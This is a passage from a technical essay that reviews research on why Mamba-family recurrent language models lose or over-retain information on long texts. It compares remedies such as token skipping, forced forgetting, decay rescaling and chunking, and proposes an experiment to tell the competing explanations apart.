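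An intervention by Li and colleagues gives better evidence. They divided the notes into four sections of 1,024 tokens each, keeping the total length the same, and let the agent rewrite only the section it had left unchanged the longest. With documents of 896,000 tokens, retention rose to 74% and accuracy rose from 22% to 50%. The capture rate was 69%, so the final notes contained the answer for about 51% of questions (74% of 69%), almost the same as the share answered correctly.

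Searching the notes for the exact answer is a crude test of whether they preserve the information. If the answer is "office", the word may appear for an unrelated reason, and the test would count a correct paraphrase as a loss.

The bottleneck may be different in a recurrent model. In the phonebook test by Yarden and colleagues, writing the target number more strongly into the state made recall nearly perfect. This suggests that the model had failed to capture the number, although a stronger entry would also be more likely to survive the tokens that followed. Since we can't search a state for a phone number, we could train one decoder to read the number from the state just after it appears and another to read it at the end of the phonebook. If the first succeeded and the second failed, the model probably captured the number and then lost it.

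## Why some measures say Mamba forgets too much and others too little

Researchers have given two opposite explanations for why Mamba fails on long texts. Ben-Kish and colleagues and Ye and colleagues found that early tokens fade out of the state, and they improved results by making the model skip unimportant tokens. In work first posted in October 2024, Chen and colleagues found that early tokens stay in the state too long, and they improved results by forcing the model to forget. Either the groups studied different problems, or at least one of the fixes works for a different reason than its inventors thought.

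### Early tokens that stay too long

Chen and colleagues first tested passkey retrieval. The official Mamba-2 models, apart from the smallest, found almost every key in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but few or none in texts longer than 16,000. In these longer texts, they failed even when the key was close to the end.

This pattern implies that reading the earlier text damages recall of the recent part. If old tokens simply decayed, the last few thousand tokens of a long text would be as easy to recall as those of a short one. Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to the interference between overlapping tokens described earlier, which builds up if nothing decays.

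To check whether tokens decay, they tracked the first token's decay product in the first eight heads of layer 38 of the 370-million-parameter model. In three of the eight, the product was still above 0.997 after 8,000 tokens. That corresponds to an average decay factor of about 0.9999996 per token, or a half-life of almost two million tokens, so these heads accumulate nearly everything written to them. They report similar heads in other layers.

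Chen and colleagues also recorded the state's values while the model read a text containing only line breaks. In some heads, the mean and variance changed sharply once the text exceeded the training length, mostly because of a few outlying channels. Identical tokens are an extreme case, since a head without decay keeps adding nearly the same numbers to the state, but they saw similar behaviour with ordinary text.

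Chen and colleagues give the official models' training length as 8,000 tokens, but Ye and colleagues give about 2,000, as do Buitrago Ruiz and Gu. The lower figure is probably right, because Gu co-designed Mamba-2. If so, the models could retrieve passkeys at up to four times their training length. The retention result holds either way, because a head that keeps 99.7% of a token for 8,000 tokens keeps at least as much of it for 2,000.

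### Forcing the model to forget

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of inducing forgetting without retraining. The simpler one multiplies every decay factor by 0.9999 and every token's B by 0.75. Over 32,768 tokens, the first multiplier alone reduces a contribution to about 4% of what it would otherwise be. They chose both values to minimise the average loss on texts of 32,000 tokens. Loss fell on long texts but rose somewhat on short ones. They attribute the rise to the smaller B, which writes each token into the state more weakly.

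The other method imitates a sliding window by subtracting an old state from the current one. The state from r tokens ago contains everything the window should exclude, and since then it has only decayed. We can therefore shrink it by the decay product since that point and take it away:

windowed state = h_t − (A_t ··· A_(t−r+1)) h_(t−r)

In the earlier scalar example with a window of two tokens, subtracting 0.81 from the final state of 2.81 leaves 2, the same as a fresh run over the last two inputs. The program has to keep only the current state, the old state, the decay between them and the last r tokens, which it needs to move the old state forward. To limit rounding errors, Chen and colleagues add up the step sizes and calculate the decay product from their sum.

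They describe the result as exactly the state the model would have after reading only the last r tokens. That is true of a single layer with fixed inputs, but not of a whole model, because each higher layer receives inputs that lower layers have already mixed with older text.

Suppose every layer has a window of 2,000 tokens. At position 10,000, the second layer's windowed state contains its inputs from position 8,001 onwards. But the first layer computed the input at 8,001 from tokens as far back as 6,002. In the 370-million-parameter model, which has 48 layers, a token could in principle affect an output almost 96,000 positions later. Older text also affects the gates inside the window. To remove its influence completely, we would have to rerun the model on only the last 2,000 tokens.

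Subtraction also lowered the loss on long texts, which is good evidence that the old contributions stored directly in each layer's state make the model's predictions worse. The result doesn't show that the model would predict better with no information from old tokens, since some of that information still arrives through the lower layers.

Another of their comparisons suggests that over-retention isn't the whole explanation. They tested an older method by Peiyuan Zhang that multiplies every step size by a constant such as 0.5. (Zhang also called it LongMamba, but it differs from Ye and colleagues' method.) Smaller steps slow the decay, so the model retains more. If over-retention were the only problem, this should have worsened the loss on long texts, but it improved the loss on them too.

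The likely reason is that smaller steps also reduce how much each token adds to the state. In a head with almost no decay, halving every step halves what accumulates, so the state after 16,000 tokens is about as large as it would otherwise be after 8,000. Chen and colleagues' multipliers also reduce what each token adds, so the multipliers' success doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. Lower loss also didn't guarantee better recall. On the passkey task, scaling the step sizes gave almost zero accuracy at every length, with every constant Chen and colleagues used.

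### State size and the training length needed

Chen and colleagues think Mamba-2 never learns to forget because its state is large enough to hold everything in a training sequence, so forgetting brings no benefit. As evidence, they trained a 370-million-parameter model from scratch on 512-token sequences. As training went on, passkey accuracy rose within that length and fell beyond it.

They then trained models of several sizes on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and looked for the shortest training length that produced forgetting. The results fit a straight line almost perfectly:

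length needed (thousands of tokens) = 5.172 × state size (millions of numbers) − 4.469

This gives about 62,000 tokens for the 370-million-parameter model, whose state has 12.9 million numbers, and about 20,000 for the 130-million-parameter model, whose state has 4.8 million. The line is based on only a few models and can't extend to very small ones, because it gives a negative length for the smallest model, whose state has 0.8 million numbers.

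In the test behind this result, a model passes if its loss over a million tokens never exceeds twice its highest loss within the training length. This doesn't measure forgetting directly, because a model could pass either because it discards old tokens or because training on longer sequences has exposed it to more states, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu would expect.

State Passing succeeds with short sequences, which also casts doubt on the need for long ones. Chen and colleagues carried the state over too, by default across 12 sequences, but still found that larger states needed much longer sequences. They tested on far longer texts than Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did, which may partly explain the disagreement.

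A model that has "learned to forget" can still keep some old information. After further training on long sequences, the 370-million-parameter model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens. The longest text from which models could retrieve a passkey grew exponentially with the size of the state. The filler in these texts is repetitive, so longer texts contain hardly any more information to store.

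### Skipping unimportant tokens

Ben-Kish and colleagues reached the opposite diagnosis for the original Mamba, where they saw accumulated step sizes erase early tokens in the layers with the highest Mamba Mean Distance. Their remedy, DeciMamba, averages each token's step size over all channels in such a layer, keeps the tokens with the largest averages and drops the rest before they reach the recurrence.

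The LongMamba method of Ye and colleagues skips tokens only in slowly decaying channels. If a token's step size is below a threshold, the method sets the decay factor to 1 and the amount written to 0, so the state passes through unchanged. Ye and colleagues choose the threshold for each text length so that the total decay over a long text matches the total over a text of the training length.

Both methods help a good deal. With DeciMamba, a 130-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,000-token passkey texts could handle 128,000 tokens instead of 16,000. In another test, the model was trained to find which of 11 documents answered a question. When it had to choose among 100 documents, its accuracy was 37.0% with DeciMamba and 5.7% without.

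Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated why skipping tokens works in *LAMB*. They gave a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model 512 tokens of text, let it generate 32 more, and examined the implicit attention weights in a slowly decaying channel. About 20% of the input tokens received 80% of the weight from the generated tokens. Eight other channels showed a similar pattern. A model can therefore ignore most tokens and still keep most of what such channels use.

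Step size was a poor predictor of which tokens matter. The weight each token received from the last 32 tokens of the prompt was a better one. Keeping the top 20% of tokens by this criterion preserved about four times as much of the later weight as choosing them by step size.

The LAMB method ranks tokens this way, with some corrections for long texts. It replaces every token's decay product with the same constant so that early tokens aren't at a disadvantage, removes small values as noise, and averages each score with those of neighbouring tokens. It then keeps the 512 or 1,024 highest-scoring tokens, along with the last 32. Without the averaging, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 34.0% to 4.5%, perhaps because a fact is useless without the words around it.

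The table compares average scores on LongBench-E, a set of 13 realistic long-text tasks, and RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks run here on texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | DeciMamba | LongMamba | LAMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-E | Mamba-1.4B | 8.4 | 13.4 | 17.3 | – |
| LongBench-E | Mamba2-1.3B | 8.2 | – | 17.3 | – |
| LongBench-E | Zamba2-1.2B | 11.4 | – | 17.8 | – |
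| RULER | Mamba2-780M | 0.2 | – | 3.1 | 33.5 |
| RULER | Mamba2-1.3B | 0.3 | – | 10.8 | 34.0 |
| RULER | Zamba2-1.2B | 5.9 | – | 26.7 | 29.3 |

Skipping tokens does little damage because the weight is concentrated on a few of them. This doesn't explain why reading every token of a long text does so much damage. Ye, Wang and colleagues measured the concentration in a text of 512 tokens, a length at which Mamba-2 works well without skipping any. Like the earlier papers, they attribute the failure on long texts to decay.

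### Why skipping would help either way

A token's step size controls both writing and erasing, so skipping the token prevents both. The table shows the effect on two simplified heads if the model keeps one token in eight, assuming each kept token writes 1.

| Head | 2,048 tokens, all read | 16,384 tokens, all read | 16,384 tokens, one in eight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay 0.999: share of the first token left | 0.13 | 0.00000008 | 0.13 |
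| No decay: total accumulated | 2,048 | 16,384 | 2,048 |

Skipping preserves the early token in the decaying head and prevents excess accumulation in the head without decay. In both heads, the state after 16,384 tokens resembles the state after a 2,048-token text. LongMamba has roughly this combined effect by design, because matching the total step size to that of a shorter text matches the total erasure and, approximately, the total amount written. Its success therefore can't show whether forgetting or accumulation was the problem. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu likewise describe skipping as a way of shortening the effective context.

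### Changing only the decay

Lu and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of decay better because they rescaled the matrix A, which in standard implementations affects how fast the state decays but not how much each token adds to it.

Lu and colleagues also found both growing and vanishing states in a single model, the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2. On long texts, its largest state norm rose several-fold while its smallest shrank. On books, the smallest norm fell from 0.0014 at 2,000 tokens to 0.0002 at 64,000. They support their account with a formula for the expected size of the state after a very long input, under simplified assumptions.

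In their simplest intervention, they multiplied A by the same constant in every layer, first testing 2 and 3. By their formula, this speeds up the decay. A constant of 2, for example, changes a decay factor of 0.999 to 0.998 and one of 0.5 to 0.25. The table shows perplexity on books.

| Model | Method | 2K tokens | 8K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | None | 9.7 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 444 |
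| Mamba-1.4B | Constant scaling of A | 44.7 | 59.6 | 63.5 | 114 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | None | 9.5 | 25.5 | 116 | 1,479 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | Constant scaling of A | 11.1 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | LongMamba | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 13.6 |

In the last two rows, scaling A makes old tokens fade faster and LongMamba makes them fade more slowly, yet both reduce the same model's perplexity from 1,479 to about 13. So retaining more or less of the old text can't be what determines the model's perplexity here.

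Lu and colleagues did better still by fitting a separate factor for each layer, using 20 sample texts of the length being tested. The Mamba-2 model then had a perplexity of 4.4 at 2,000 tokens and 4.7 at 64,000. These figures are hard to interpret because the original model, which already works well at 2,000 tokens, has a perplexity of 9.5 there. Either the fitting improves more than the handling of long texts, or the evaluations differed in some other way. The table above doesn't have this problem, since its three Mamba-2 rows start at similar values.

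### Too many facts in a short text

A recurrent model can also run out of usable memory well within its training length. *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* tests Falcon-Mamba on lists of key-value pairs, all padded to 1,200 tokens. With few pairs, the model gave the right value slightly more than 80% of the time. As the number of pairs approached 160, the model could recall only a handful of them. Since the length was fixed, the number of facts must have caused the drop.

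The paper's remedy, called OPRM, splits a long text into chunks and runs the model on each separately, with the question attached. It discards chunks for which the model outputs that the answer is missing, then answers from the chunk that gives the most confident prediction. On the LongBench tasks, OPRM improved the overall scores of four large recurrent or hybrid models by 14% to 51%.

Extra text can substantially lower a model's score. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, in texts longer than 8,000 words, Falcon-Mamba scored 18.4 when it read the whole text, 27.6 when it read one 3,000-token chunk chosen at random, and 35.2 when it read the chunk on which it was most confident.

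Chunking also beat the methods designed to counter fading. In the document-finding test with 60 documents, a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model scored 23.3% on its own, 24.7% with DeciMamba and 77.0% with OPRM. This favours accumulation over fading as the explanation, but not decisively, because each chunk is also within the model's training length. The results on 1,200-token lists don't have that ambiguity and show that accumulation alone can ruin recall, but they don't show that it causes the rise in perplexity on long texts.

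### Which reconciliations hold up

The measures may disagree partly because the studies used different models. Ben-Kish and colleagues studied the original Mamba, while Chen and colleagues mainly studied Mamba-2, whose state is about eight times as large in a model of similar size. A larger state makes over-retention more plausible. The scaling results also suggest a real difference between the models, since faster decay rescued Mamba-2 with little downside but badly hurt the original Mamba's performance even at 2,000 tokens.

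But the two models also have much in common. LongMamba roughly doubled both models' LongBench-E scores, and State Passing fixed both models. Chen and colleagues found that the original Mamba fails the passkey test in much the same way as Mamba-2.

The DeciMamba paper even contains a hint of trouble with recent tokens. On passkey texts, the step sizes in layer 16 of the original Mamba were informative for roughly the first 10,000 tokens and noisy after that. Ben-Kish and colleagues suggest that the noise comes from poor flow of information from early text, but a disturbed state in the lower layers could produce it just as well.

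Ben-Kish and colleagues averaged step sizes over all channels of a layer, while Chen and colleagues singled out the heads with the strongest retention. Both descriptions can be true of the same layer. Suppose a layer has eight heads with A = −1, and the step sizes add up to 0.003 in each of three heads and to 30 in each of the other five. Retention calculated from the average sum, 18.75, is less than a hundred-millionth of the first token, but the three heads each retain 99.7% of it. Lu and colleagues found a wide range of state norms in Mamba-2, which makes such a mixture likely there. The mixture is consistent with the exponential-decay theorem because the decay factors can be very close to 1.

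A model can lose our surveyor's name either because the name's own contribution shrinks or because the combined contribution of the other tokens grows. Suppose that reading the name from the state also picks up 0.0001 of every other token's contribution. In a head without decay, the name contributes 1, and the other tokens together contribute 0.2 after 2,000 tokens and 1.6 after 16,000. In a head with a decay of 0.999 per token, the other tokens together never contribute more than 0.1, but a name at the start of a 16,000-token text contributes only 0.0000001 by the end.

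Both heads lose a name at the start of the long text, but only the head without decay loses one near the end. Fading therefore can't explain the failures Chen and colleagues reported with passkeys near the end of the text. Those failures could come from accumulation, or from a state so unfamiliar that the rest of the model can't use it.

**A return to familiar states.** The explanation that covers the most evidence is that these methods work by keeping the model in states it is familiar with. Skipping tokens makes a long text affect the state like a short one. Subtraction limits each layer's state to the contributions of r tokens. With Chen and colleagues' multipliers, a head that previously had no decay can accumulate at most 0.75 × 10,000 = 7,500 tokens' worth of writing, however long the text. Scaling A also limits growth. State Passing instead makes the model familiar with the states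 it will reach, and it succeeds even though it produces larger states.

It also explains why opposite changes to retention lead to almost the same perplexity, but it explains recall less well. A familiar state may still lack the fact needed to answer a question, which is probably why LongMamba and LAMB differ so much on RULER. Both keep the state within a familiar range, but LAMB is better at selecting what goes into it.

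### An experiment to separate the explanations

Every remedy so far changes several things at once. A better experiment would make one change at a time, in every layer of an official Mamba-2 model, and test it on 16,000-token passkey texts with the key near the start or near the end. Once we know the gates, the unrolled sum separates each token's contribution to the state, so we can adjust the key and the filler independently. To change only the state's magnitude, we can rescale what the model reads from each head, because shrinking the stored state would amount to extra decay.

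| Change | If the key fades | If other tokens drown out the key | If the state is too large to be familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the key's contribution to its level after 2,000 tokens | Recall of early keys returns | Little effect | Little effect |
| Subtract the filler's contributions and keep the key's | Little effect | Recall returns | Recall returns |
| Shrink each head's output to its usual size, with the mix of tokens unchanged | No effect | No effect | Recall returns |

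Repeating the experiment with the original Mamba would show whether the two models fail for different reasons. The last change tests only the size of the numbers in the state, but a state could also be unfamiliar because its numbers occur in unusual combinations.

A simpler test, which needs no intervention, would be to measure the decay products in the heads of layer 38 before and after State Passing. If the three heads still keep over 99% of the first token once the model predicts well on long texts, strong retention was not the problem. If their retention drops sharply, State Passing has trained the model to forget, much as Chen and colleagues would expect.
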